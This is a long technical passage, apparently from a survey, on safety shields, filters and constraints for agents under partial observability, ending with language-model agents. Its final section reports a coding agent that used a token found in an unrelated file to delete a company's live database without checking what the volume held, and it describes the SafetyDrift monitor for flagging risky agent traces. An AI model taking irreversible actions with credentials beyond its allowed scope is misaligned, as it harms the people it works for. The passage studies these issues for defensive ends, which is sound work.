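The shield can also reduce performance. In one task, a rover must cross a grid without running out of fuel. In very short episodes, an unshielded rover did better because it risked running out of fuel to reach the goal, while the shielded one turned back to refuel. In the task with the faster robot, the shield barely changed the reward because it mostly blocked collisions that were already very unlikely.

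The guarantees of avoiding failure and reaching the goal require a model that contains every transition that can occur, because a missing transition can invalidate both. Extra transitions that never occur do not affect the guarantee of avoiding failure, but the agent may lose the guarantee of reaching its goal.

Computing the shield took under three minutes for each of these tasks, the largest of which had 5,976 states, but the time rises steeply with size. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part has its own shield, and the agent may take only actions that every shield allows. For each of four tasks, the table shows the largest version for which a single shield could be computed and the next version up. "Timed out" means the computation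 took more than 100,000 seconds.

| Task | States in the whole model | Time for one shield (s) | States in a part | Time for all parts (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Refuel | 4,609 | timed out | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Evade | 16,391 | timed out | 7,121 | 1,609 |
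| Intercept | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Intercept | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 |

Carr and colleagues describe this as an improvement of two orders of magnitude in size, but the sizes in the table grow only 1.6 to 5 times within each task. For an even larger version of Evade, the parts took 9,601 seconds and the whole model was too big to build in time, so its size is unknown. The method is a clear improvement, but the evidence for a hundredfold gain is weak.

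Agents with the divided shield had no violations. During learning, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents without a shield. After learning, agents with either kind of shield succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 40% for agents without one. The violation counts for agents without a shield are identical to those in the 2022 study, which used six tasks instead of four, so they are probably not new measurements.

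An agent can also use such shields while it plans. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) added them to a planner that simulates thousands of possible futures before each step. They divided a grid into rooms and worked backwards from the goal, so that leaving a room counted as success only if the robot could win from the next one. In their largest task, with 1.2 million states, they could not compute a single shield within an hour. The divided shield prevented all visits to unsafe states, compared with 1.9 visits per run without a shield. However, the average return fell from 1,008 to 540, even with the better of two ways of applying the shield.

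This planner represents its belief by a sample of states, starting each run with 10,000. A state with probability 0.0001 has a 37% chance of not appearing in such a sample. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the shield may then overlook an unsafe state. Such an omission hardly affects an ordinary estimate of expected reward, but a guarantee of certainty depends on every state in the support, however unlikely.

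### How hard the general problem is

The difficulty caused by the number of supports is inherent in the problem. Deciding whether an agent can reach its goal with probability 1 and never fail is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time. The agent may also need memory that grows exponentially with the number of states.

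The complexity results are different for questions about reward or about probabilities other than 0 and 1, and they depend on the length of the run. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the main results for finite horizons in 1987, and Madani, Hanks and Condon proved undecidability for infinite horizons in 1999. In the table, a finite horizon is no longer than the number of states.

| Question | Horizon | What the agent observes | Difficulty |
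|---|---|---|---|
| Can it earn at least a given reward? | finite | the state | polynomial time |
| Can it earn at least a given reward? | finite | part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Can it earn at least a given reward? | finite | nothing | NP-complete |
| Can it reach the goal with more than a given probability? | infinite | part of the state, or nothing | undecidable |
| Can it reach the goal with probability 1 and never fail? | infinite | part of the state | EXPTIME-complete |

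PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete problems. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

The finite problem is easier when the agent has no observations, because a plan is then a fixed list of actions. A computer can check a proposed list quickly by updating the belief after each action. Finding a good list is still hard, as a version of the 3SAT problem shows. Suppose the environment picks a hidden clause at random, and the agent then chooses true or false for each variable in turn. The agent fails if none of its choices satisfies that clause. Because it never learns which clause was picked, it can be certain of avoiding failure only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether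 a blind agent can be perfectly safe for even a limited number of steps is therefore NP-hard.

Over an infinite horizon, a blind agent can choose among infinitely many lists of actions, and the best probability may be a limit that no single list attains. The robot with the 90% sensor also faces a limit of this kind. By repeating the look action, it can bring its risk arbitrarily close to zero, but it cannot deliver the parcel with a risk of exactly zero. The risk is easy to calculate for this robot, but no algorithm can calculate it for every POMDP.

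If a designer requires safety with certainty, it is decidable whether any policy meets the requirement, but one unlikely state can make it impossible to meet. Requiring a 99% probability of safety is often more sensible, but over an infinite horizon an exact answer may be impossible to compute. Practical methods approximate the best policy or use a finite horizon.

### Shields for imperfect perception

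All these shields need a list of the observations that each state can produce. That is feasible in a grid world, but a camera would require a model of every image that a place can produce. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's single guess into a set of guesses. It works as follows:

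1. Train a network to estimate the probability of each state from an image.
2. Take labelled images that were not used for training, and record how improbable the network considered the true state in each.
3. Set a cut-off that the true state passes in, say, 95% of these images, with a small correction for the size of the sample.
4. For a new image, keep every state that passes the cut-off.

The resulting set of states contains the true state with probability at least 95% if new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The shield then allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. The set serves as a belief support, except that it may not contain the true state.

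With the robot's 90% sensor, a 90% set need only contain the landing that the sensor indicates. The robot crosses, with the same risk of 0.02 as before. A 95% set must include both landings, and there may be no action that is acceptable in both. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck. A stuck agent could stop or ask for help, which may be better than guessing, but it will not finish its task by itself.

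The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The network used 240 × 320 pixel images to choose among 15 combinations of position and heading. The dataset had 5,500 images, 15% of which were reserved for step 2. Raising the required coverage from 95% to 99% and 99.5% made failures rarer, but the robot got stuck more often because the sets became larger. The robot completed more runs at 95% than with a shield that used only the network's best guess, but it often completed fewer at the higher settings.

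The coverage guarantee applies to single images, and errors accumulate over a run. If errors at 99% coverage were independent, 26% of 30-step runs would include at least one set without the true state. The labelled images also came from random positions, whereas a shielded robot visits some places more than others, so the 99% figure may not hold for the images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for perfect perception but leave one for imperfect perception to future work. With perfect perception, if the shield allows only actions whose risk over a fixed number of steps is at most $\lambda$, and the agent never gets stuck, the chance of failure within $n$ steps is at most $1 - (1-\lambda)^n$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest setting in their tests, this bound allows up to a 96% chance of failure within 30 steps.

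### Filters on learned representations

A network that identifies the state still needs someone to list the possible states, but a world model does not. A world model is a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, called its latent, and predicts how the latent will change after an action. A latent safety filter is a shield that treats the latent as if it were the state. As *AnySafe* (2025) describes, the filter adds a classifier that recognises failures from the latent, then uses the world model as a simulator to learn which actions lead to them.

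Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, train a related system from camera images. It learns a function that should be positive for safe latent states and negative for unsafe ones, and penalises the policy when the function's value falls too quickly towards negative values. This reduced violations in simulated driving and navigation tasks, but Zhan and colleagues note that partial observability rules out a formal guarantee. The method also needs a detector that reports violations during training.

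A latent state may lack the information that safety depends on. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this with a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. One version of the filter learned from an ordinary colour camera, and the other also had an infrared camera. In 20 trials, the version with infrared always prevented overheating, while the colour-only version failed 85% of the time.

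Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because the colour image does not reveal whether the wax is already too hot. Accuracy is a poor way to detect such a gap. A simple classifier using the colour image labelled 87% of wax images correctly, but most of this came from the fact that one label was much more common. When they gave both labels equal weight, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They propose measuring instead what share of the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$ an observation $X$ removes:

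$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$. The colour image removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty, and the infrared image an estimated 80%.

In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The image from a colour camera removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice had already spilled. But it didn't show whether the bottle was full, so the robot couldn't tell in advance whether tilting it would cause a spill. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only the colour image predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that then caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake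 only once.

These failures differ from the robot's confusion on the landings. A designer who writes a POMDP for the pan includes temperature in the state, so an agent without a thermometer can at least be uncertain about it. A latent learned only from colour images may not represent temperature at all, so the agent cannot even be uncertain about it. Kim and colleagues therefore let the world model learn from infrared images during training, even when the robot will later have only a colour camera. For the bottle, they adjust the controller's caution according to how well the model predicts failures. Both remedies made the robot safer and more conservative, but they work only if the designer already suspects which quantity is missing. Osogami cites the difficulty of observing the relevant state as a reason to judge sequences of actions instead.

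Missing information can also make a filter block safe actions. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have the same latent, any filter that blocks an action in the dangerous situation must also block it in the safe one. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this effect from recorded transitions that they label safe or hazardous. They group similar latents and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose one cell contains 90 safe transitions and 10 hazards, and the other cells contain 300 safe transitions and no hazards. The overlap is 90/390, or about 23%.

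They prove that any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions, because it has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe transitions in it. Refusing only those cells achieves the minimum. A real filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, and larger cells usually have more overlap, so the number is useful mainly for comparing latents at the same resolution.

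Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a task in which a planner steers a ball past a block. The first trains a safety classifier on the latent of an existing world model. The second uses the safety labels while training the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate network to extract safety information from the same images. The separate network had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. It can recover details that the world model discarded, but only if the camera captured them, so it would not help a robot judge the temperature of wax from an image that doesn't reveal it.

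Conformal prediction can also limit the probability of accepting a hazardous action to a chosen level $\delta$. The limit holds for any latent representation and even for a badly trained classifier, which would refuse more safe actions. It requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ recorded hazards that the designer did not use for training, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. The strictest limits are therefore hardest to obtain where failures are too damaging to collect.

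## When safety depends on what happened before

A rule can concern the past even when the agent sees everything about the present. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends e-mails and payments for a user and may never send any recipient more than a fixed amount per day. If the limit is 100, the assistant may send Ana 40 when it has already sent her 50 that day, but not when it has already sent her 70.

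Suppose the state is the balance of the user's account, which the assistant can read exactly. The balance is a Markov state, because the balance and the next transfer determine the next balance. But the balance is the same whether the assistant has sent 80 to Ana and 20 to Ben or 20 to Ana and 80 to Ben, and sending another 40 to Ana breaks the rule only in the first case. Reading the balance more accurately wouldn't help, so this problem differs from the delivery robot's inability to tell two landings apart.

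Many safety rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, an assistant must not send anything after the user has revoked its access, and it must not take several individually harmless steps that together leak data. Researchers call such rules history-dependent or non-Markovian.

### Bad prefixes

A rule about the past divides all possible sequences of actions into those that comply and those that don't. Let $P$ be the set of endless sequences that comply. A bad prefix is a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. A rule is a safety property if every sequence that breaks it has a bad prefix:

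$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } n,\;\; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P \;\text{ for every continuation } y$$

Here $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ steps of $x$. Ray takes this definition from a 1987 paper by Alpern and Schneider. Every violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps, and no later step can undo it.

The daily cap is a safety property. If the assistant sends Ana 60, then 30, then 20, those three transfers are a bad prefix. Ana may return 10 in the evening, but the assistant has still sent her 110. By contrast, "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because the confirmation could still come no matter how long a payment has gone unconfirmed.

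When costs can be negative, it matters whether a limit applies at every moment or only at the end. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study rules under which the running total of costs may never exceed a budget $B$ at any point in a run of $H$ steps:

$$\Pr\Big[\,\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \;\text{ for every } k \le H\Big] = 1$$

In their example, a car's fuel use is the cost, its tank capacity is the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost. With a 50-litre tank, a trip that burns 60 litres and then adds 50 has a final total of only 10, which is within the budget. But the car would run out of fuel before it reached the pump. If costs are never negative, limiting the final total is enough, because the total can't fall.

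### Recording the past in the state

The standard way to handle history-dependent rules is to enlarge the state until it records enough of the past. The full history is always enough, but a short summary often works. For the daily cap, the state only needs to record how much the assistant may still send to each recipient today.

| Proposed transfer | Left for Ana | Left for Ben | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
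| 60 to Ana | 100 | 100 | yes |
| 30 to Ben | 40 | 100 | yes |
| 50 to Ana | 40 | 70 | no |
| 40 to Ana | 40 | 70 | yes |

At midnight both budgets return to 100. If the state includes the budgets, sending Ana 50 when the budget for her has 40 left is an ordinary unsafe state-action pair. The designer can also mark every state with a negative budget as a failure. Safe sets, safety critics and shields then work as before.

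The same trick works for costs that are discounted over time. For the remaining budget $\eta_h$, Wachi and colleagues then use the update

$$\eta_0 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c(s_h, a_h)}{\gamma}$$

where $\xi$ is the limit on the total. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost one step later counts only 0.9 times as much, so a leftover budget of 9 is enough for a cost of 10 at the next step.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the agent choose how to divide its risk budget among the possible next states. For a limit on the expected total cost, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) divides the budget by a fixed formula instead:

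$$\delta' = V(s') + \frac{\delta - Q(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

where $\delta$ is the current budget, $Q(s,a)$ is the lowest expected total cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state. Each possible next state receives what it needs plus an equal share of what is spare. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.20 for falls and drives fast in the corridor, which needs 0.10. The landing then gets a budget of 0.10 and the ramp gets 1.10, which average 0.20. The method is simple, but it wastes a little, because a robot on the ramp has no use for a budget above 1.

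A designer can also add a budget to a POMDP, since an agent that can't see the whole state may still know how much it has spent. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for agents that start each task with a randomly drawn budget, and limits the probability of overspending separately for each starting budget. A 5% limit on the average probability would be weaker, because with two equally likely budgets, an agent could overspend in 10% of tasks with the smaller budget if it never overspent with the larger one.

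### The price of a larger state

With a cap of 100 whole units, each recipient's remaining budget can take 101 values. For every state in the original model, there are therefore $101^3$, or about 1.03 million, combinations of remaining budgets with three recipients, and about $10^{20}$ with ten. If the assistant counts in hundredths of a unit, there are about a trillion combinations with three recipients.

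A shield that only enforces the cap can keep one counter for each recipient who has received money today. Its memory then grows in proportion to the number of recipients, and it never has to list these combinations. The combinations are a problem for an agent that has to plan or learn which payments to make, at least if it treats each one as a separate state.

McMahan and Zhu reduce the number by including only totals that can occur. They start from a total of zero, add every total the agent can reach by an action that cannot exceed the budget, and repeat this for each step. If every transfer is 50 or 100, for example, each recipient's total can only be 0, 50 or 100, so three recipients need 27 combinations.

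In the worst case, the number of totals doubles with every step. If an agent can choose whether to make payments of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each combination of payments has a different total, so 15 payments give 32,768 totals. In tests on problems with one state, two actions and random costs, McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute for 15 steps.

They also tested a faster method that rounds each cost down to a multiple of some unit $\ell$. Rounding understates the cost of each step by less than $\ell$, so a run of $H$ steps can exceed the budget by at most $H\ell$. When they allowed an excess of up to 10%, they solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds. A designer who can't accept any excess can lower the budget beforehand. But even a small reduction can sacrifice a lot of reward, because a budget of 99 rules out a cost of exactly 100.

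No exact method is likely to be fast in every case, because even a problem with a single state can contain the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. An agent faces the same choice if it can take or leave one item at each step, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost.

With two budgets, finding any policy that complies can be NP-hard. Suppose an agent must charge each number in a list to one of two accounts, and each account's limit is half the sum of the list. The agent can comply only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard. The payments assistant doesn't have this difficulty, because it can always comply by sending nothing.

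*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a better approximation for a single budget. Its algorithm takes polynomial time to find a nearly optimal policy that never exceeds the budget. The enlarged state records how much reward the agent still has to earn, rather than the cost so far, because rounding a reward only makes the policy slightly worse, while rounding a cost can lead it to exceed the budget. The algorithm doesn't extend to several such budgets.

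### What an agent loses by forgetting

When a state is Markov and the agent only maximises reward, it gains nothing by remembering the past. McMahan and Zhu show that this can fail completely once a rule limits the running total. Their counterexample has one state, two steps and a budget $B$:

- In the first step, the cost is $B$ or 0 with equal probability, whatever the agent does.
- In the second step, one action earns a reward $x$ and costs $B$, and the other earns nothing and costs nothing.

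In terms of payments, suppose a standing order sends Ana either 100 or nothing each morning, and the assistant can pay her invoice for 100 each afternoon. An assistant that remembers what happened in the morning pays the invoice only if the standing order sent nothing. It never exceeds the cap and earns $x/2$ on average.

An assistant without memory pays with the same probability $p$ in both cases, so it exceeds the cap with probability $p/2$. The rule allows no violations, so $p$ must be 0 and the assistant earns nothing. Since $x$ can be arbitrarily large, a policy without memory can do arbitrarily worse than one with memory.

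A limit on the expected total cost doesn't solve this. If the limit is $B$, the forgetful assistant can make each payment with probability 1/2, because $B/2 + B/2 = B$. It then spends $2B$ in a quarter of all runs. Lowering the limit to $B/2$ prevents this, but only because the assistant then never pays.

An agent that remembers its total also has no need to randomise. Under a limit on average risk, the delivery robot's best policy was to toss a coin in the corridor. Under an anytime constraint, a compliant policy never takes an action that could break the budget, however small the probability. If it chooses at random among several actions, all of them comply, so the agent can always take the best one. McMahan and Zhu prove that some optimal compliant policy chooses each action without randomness, based on the state, the time step and the total so far.

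### Learning the rule from examples

The designer has to know the rule to add a budget to the state, but sometimes people can recognise a violation without being able to write down a limit. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane. This may be acceptable at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed limit on time outside the lane would not capture the difference.

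An earlier experiment shows how an agent can learn a history-dependent rule from examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) used nine simulated tasks, each with a rule that neither the agent nor the safety model was given. A two-legged walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. A ball or car moving in a circle was allowed to spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. A building's server room was not allowed to be too hot for two steps in a row.

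Writing the 20-step rule into the state would be awkward. A count of steps outside the zone isn't enough, because the agent also has to know when each of them will drop out of the window. Twenty steps can form about 1.05 million patterns of inside and outside, of which 1,351 comply. Low and Kumar instead trained a neural network to build a summary of the past:

1. They let an ordinary agent learn each task without any safety rule, and saved about 400,000 of its trajectories.
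2. A script that knew the rule labelled each trajectory safe or unsafe.
3. A recurrent network, which reads a trajectory one step at a time and updates a short list of numbers as it goes, learned to predict the labels. It gives each step a probability of being safe, and multiplies these to get the probability for the whole trajectory.
4. A new agent learned the task with the network's list of numbers as an extra input, so that it could take the past into account.

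The network classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly. In the walking, ball and car tasks, the new agent met the target of complying with the true rule in at least 90% of its trajectories and still earned a good reward.

Low and Kumar then trained an agent whose policy saw only the current state. It used the same network's safety scores during training but not the summary of the past. This agent could not fully comply, and it did worse on the walker, a one-legged hopper and the car moving in a circle. But it still did reasonably well on almost every task, which may seem surprising given the one-state counterexample.

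Low and Kumar suggest that the current state gives indirect clues about the past. For instance, a walker that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a few steps ago. An agent without memory can also comply with a limit on average speed by staying below it at every step. In the counterexample, the state contains no clues and the only cautious option earns no reward. How much an agent needs memory therefore depends on the task as well as the rule.

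The designer can also use the probabilities to express the learned rule as an ordinary constrained MDP. If $p_t$ is the probability for step $t$, the designer gives that step a cost of $-\log p_t$ and limits the expected total to $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. This guarantees an average predicted probability of at least 90%, but it is stricter than necessary. Suppose the network assigns a 100% chance of being safe to 95% of an agent's trajectories and a 1% chance to the rest. The average is about 95%, but the expected cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, which exceeds the limit. The extra strictness was useful, because the agent missed the 90% target on all seven robot tasks when Low and Kumar adjusted the penalty using the exact condition instead.

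*TraCeS* designs its network so that no continuation can make a bad prefix safe. The network's estimate of the probability that a trajectory has not yet broken the rule can only stay the same or fall as the trajectory gets longer. A sharp fall at one step suggests that the violation happened there, even though the labels cover only whole trajectories or long stretches of them. In tests, the largest falls typically came near the step where the hidden total crossed its limit.

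In the main comparison, the hidden rule was a total cost of at most 25. Low and colleagues labelled between about 2,700 and 5,800 trajectories for each of eight tasks, and the agent that used the learned rule kept its average cost below 25 on all of them. A standard method that knew the true costs exceeded 25 on three. Compared with that method, the agent earned less reward on seven tasks (up to 21% less). Its average cost was lower on five tasks but higher on the other three, so giving up reward did not always make it safer. Individual runs can exceed 25 even when the average doesn't, and some probably did on the walker, where the average was 24.1.

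In both studies, a computer produced nearly all the labels using rules the researchers had written. In one small test of *TraCeS*, a person labelled 100 trajectories for each training run by whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps. The method complied more often than two alternatives, but a fall is much easier to recognise than an unacceptable lane change.

### What a check before each action can enforce

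A shield for the payments assistant sees each proposed action and the record of what the assistant has already done. It has to decide before the action takes effect, because it can't take back a payment. Ray asks which rules such a shield can enforce under two requirements:

- Whatever the assistant proposes, the actions that go through never form a bad prefix.
- If the proposed sequence complies with the rule, every action goes through unchanged.

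Ray proves that a shield can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property that allows at least one sequence, and the shield can compute from the record whether a sequence is a bad prefix. The record can include answers that the shield cannot work out by itself, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list.

One direction of the proof is simple. If the shield can recognise bad prefixes, it blocks any action that would complete one and allows everything else.

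Conversely, if the rule is not a safety property, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though every finite beginning of that sequence has a compliant continuation. If the assistant proposes this sequence one action at a time, the shield must allow each action, because the sequence up to that point could still be continued in a way that complies. The shield therefore allows the whole violation. Ray shows that replacing actions or blocking at random does not help in this case.

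For example, a shield in this model can't enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. It must allow the payment, because a confirmation may follow, and if none does, the money has already gone. Software that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but the shield can't delay actions. The designer can instead require confirmation before payment. An unconfirmed payment then breaks the rule immediately, so the shield can block it.

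The theorem assumes that blocking an action is harmless. This is reasonable for the daily cap, because sending nothing never breaks it. It is wrong for the delivery robot on the ramp, which falls even if the shield blocks every action. It is also wrong for a rule that a confirmation must follow each payment within an hour. A violation of this rule is complete after a finite time, but it happens because the hour runs out, which the shield can't prevent by blocking actions. In these cases the designer has to look further ahead, as when computing the safe set.

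Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray compares two systems that behave identically without a shield. After a shield blocks the first action, one system proposes no more violations, while the other may propose a new one. We therefore can't tell from logs recorded without a shield how often a shield will have to intervene.

Designers may also want to check rules before using them. A rule that can never block anything is probably a mistake. But if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can always tell whether a rule can block something, because two such counters can simulate any computer program. Daily caps avoid this problem because their counters only go up, so the analysis can treat all totals above the cap as equal. It also needs to follow only one recipient, because the rule treats each recipient separately.

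To enforce a cap, the shield needs only names, amounts and a clock that the assistant can't alter. Another of Ray's rules forbids sending personal data to anyone not on an approved list. To apply it, the shield has to determine from a message's meaning whether it contains personal data. The theorem assumes that this is done correctly, but in practice it is done by a classifier that can be wrong.

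## When the state cannot be written down: language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an e-mail, and then reads the result. The model chooses each action using only its context, a text that contains its instructions and a record of what it has done and read so far. Whether an action does harm often depends on files, people and permissions that the context leaves out or describes wrongly, so the context should not be treated as the state.

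### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it ran into a problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The volume also held the live data, so a single request removed the database and its volume-level backups.

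The agent sent the request with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, who wrote that the company had created this token only to add and remove web domains. He did not know it could also delete volumes.

When Crane then asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume (reply printed in gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production*, 2026). An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but Abdelwahab also suggests on Railway's blog that an agent may have a wrong model of the difference between staging and production.

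If the volume had been used only by staging, the agent could have sent the same command from the same context without harming the live system. A designer who labels contexts and commands as safe or unsafe therefore cannot separate the harmless deletion from the disastrous one. The same problem arose with the delivery robot's two identical landings. A shield that tracked the belief support would have blocked the deletion, because a shared volume was one of the possibilities. But someone would first have had to model which environments use each volume.

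The missing facts can also be about people. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that helps a child prepare food. If the chatbot suggests taking a bowl, the child may choose a metal one and later put it in the microwave. The danger depends on what the bowl is made of and what the child knows, and the conversation may mention neither. In the paper, the full state combines the state of the world with the internal states of the AI and the human, and in general neither the AI nor the human has access to all of it.

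A complete context contains the full history, so it is a Markov state, but different worlds can produce the same history. Contexts also have a maximum length, so the agent may lose the start of its history during a long run.

### Defining, representing and observing the state

A designer can lack a usable state for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

The first is that nobody knows which facts to include. The deletion showed that the state should have contained the token's permissions, but PocketOS had no reason to list them beforehand because it believed the token only managed domains. The failure set can be just as hard to write down. evhub, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, notes that for an engineer outside the system, any unintended failure is an accident. This is enough to judge an event afterwards, but anyone building a shield must specify in advance which events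 it should prevent.

A designer may also know which fact matters but be unable to represent it in a form a program can use. The condition "this e-mail reveals confidential information" is easy to state in words, but whether it is true depends on what the message means and what the recipient already knows, which no simple variable captures.

Finally, a fact may be easy to define and represent but hard to observe. A list of the environments that use each volume would have been a good representation, and the agent could probably have looked it up. The agent cannot observe other facts, such as whether a recipient will forward a message.

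An extra check or sensor can solve an observation problem, and a better classifier may solve a representation problem, but neither helps when nobody has thought of the relevant fact. Several groups have still constructed states for language-model agents. These states differ mainly in how much of the past they include.

### Three risk variables

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, summarise everything an agent has done with three variables:

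- the most sensitive data it has accessed (none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials);
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used (reading, writing files, running code or using the network);
- whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

The first two values never fall, so they preserve information about the past, like the budgets in an augmented state. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, if an agent has read a password, its risk level is elevated. If it also makes an irreversible network request, the level is violated.

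This state doesn't record the order of events. Suppose an agent e-mails a public press release, reads a sensitive file, then permanently deletes a temporary file. It has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, so this counts as a violation under the rules, although no sensitive data has left the computer. The PocketOS deletion would also have counted as a violation, because the agent had read a credential and sent an irreversible request. But so would deleting a volume used only for staging, because the state doesn't record what a volume contains.

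Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in simulated environments and recorded 357 traces, or runs, with an average of 8.3 steps. From 285 of them, they estimated how the risk level changes from one step to the next:

| Current level | Stays the same | Rises without a violation | Violation at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| elevated | 81% | 12% | 7% |
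| critical | 93% | 0% | 7% |

The risk level is not Markov, because earlier levels help predict the next one. A model that uses only the current level predicts the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Accuracy rises to 81.6% with the last two levels and to 83.6% with the last three. A statistical test also rejects the Markov property (p < 0.001). Dhodapkar and Pishori keep the one-step model because it is simpler and faster.

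The 75.3% is also less impressive than it sounds. The most likely next level in the table is always the current one, so a model that picks the most likely level always predicts no change.

Accuracy also does not show that a state is useful for safety. When Dhodapkar and Pishori removed the variable for sensitive data, accuracy on the test traces rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. They kept the variable anyway, which seems right, because without it the rules cannot distinguish running code on public data from running code with credentials. A state that leaves out important information can be easier to predict, as in the model whose only state is "world".

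The three variables leave out the type of task, which turned out to matter a great deal:

| Type of task | Traces | Traces with a violation | Risk of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from "mild", 97% from "elevated" |
| data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| system administration | 90 | 4 | below 5% |
| code debugging | 67 | 2 | below 5% |

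When all tasks are pooled, an agent at "mild" has a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with only 30% for an agent at "critical". This is because agents at "mild" are more often doing communication tasks. Leaving task type out of the state probably also explains part of the benefit of memory, since earlier levels give clues about the task type.

### What the SafetyDrift monitor adds

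Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore give their monitor the type of task and estimate separate transition probabilities for each type. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability of a violation within a set number of steps exceeds a threshold. They tested it on 72 traces, 38 of which contained a violation, and compared it with a keyword filter and with a language model that judged each step.

| Method | Violations detected | False alarms on safe traces |
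|---|---|---|
| keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| language model, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| language model, last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

A much simpler rule does equally well. It flags every research, communication and data-handling task before it starts, regardless of the agent's behaviour. Across all 357 traces, this catches 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raises 20 false alarms on the 171 safe traces (11.7%). The test traces had the same mix of task types and violations, so the rule should catch about 36 of the 38 violations there and raise about 4 false alarms on the 34 safe traces, which matches the monitor's results.

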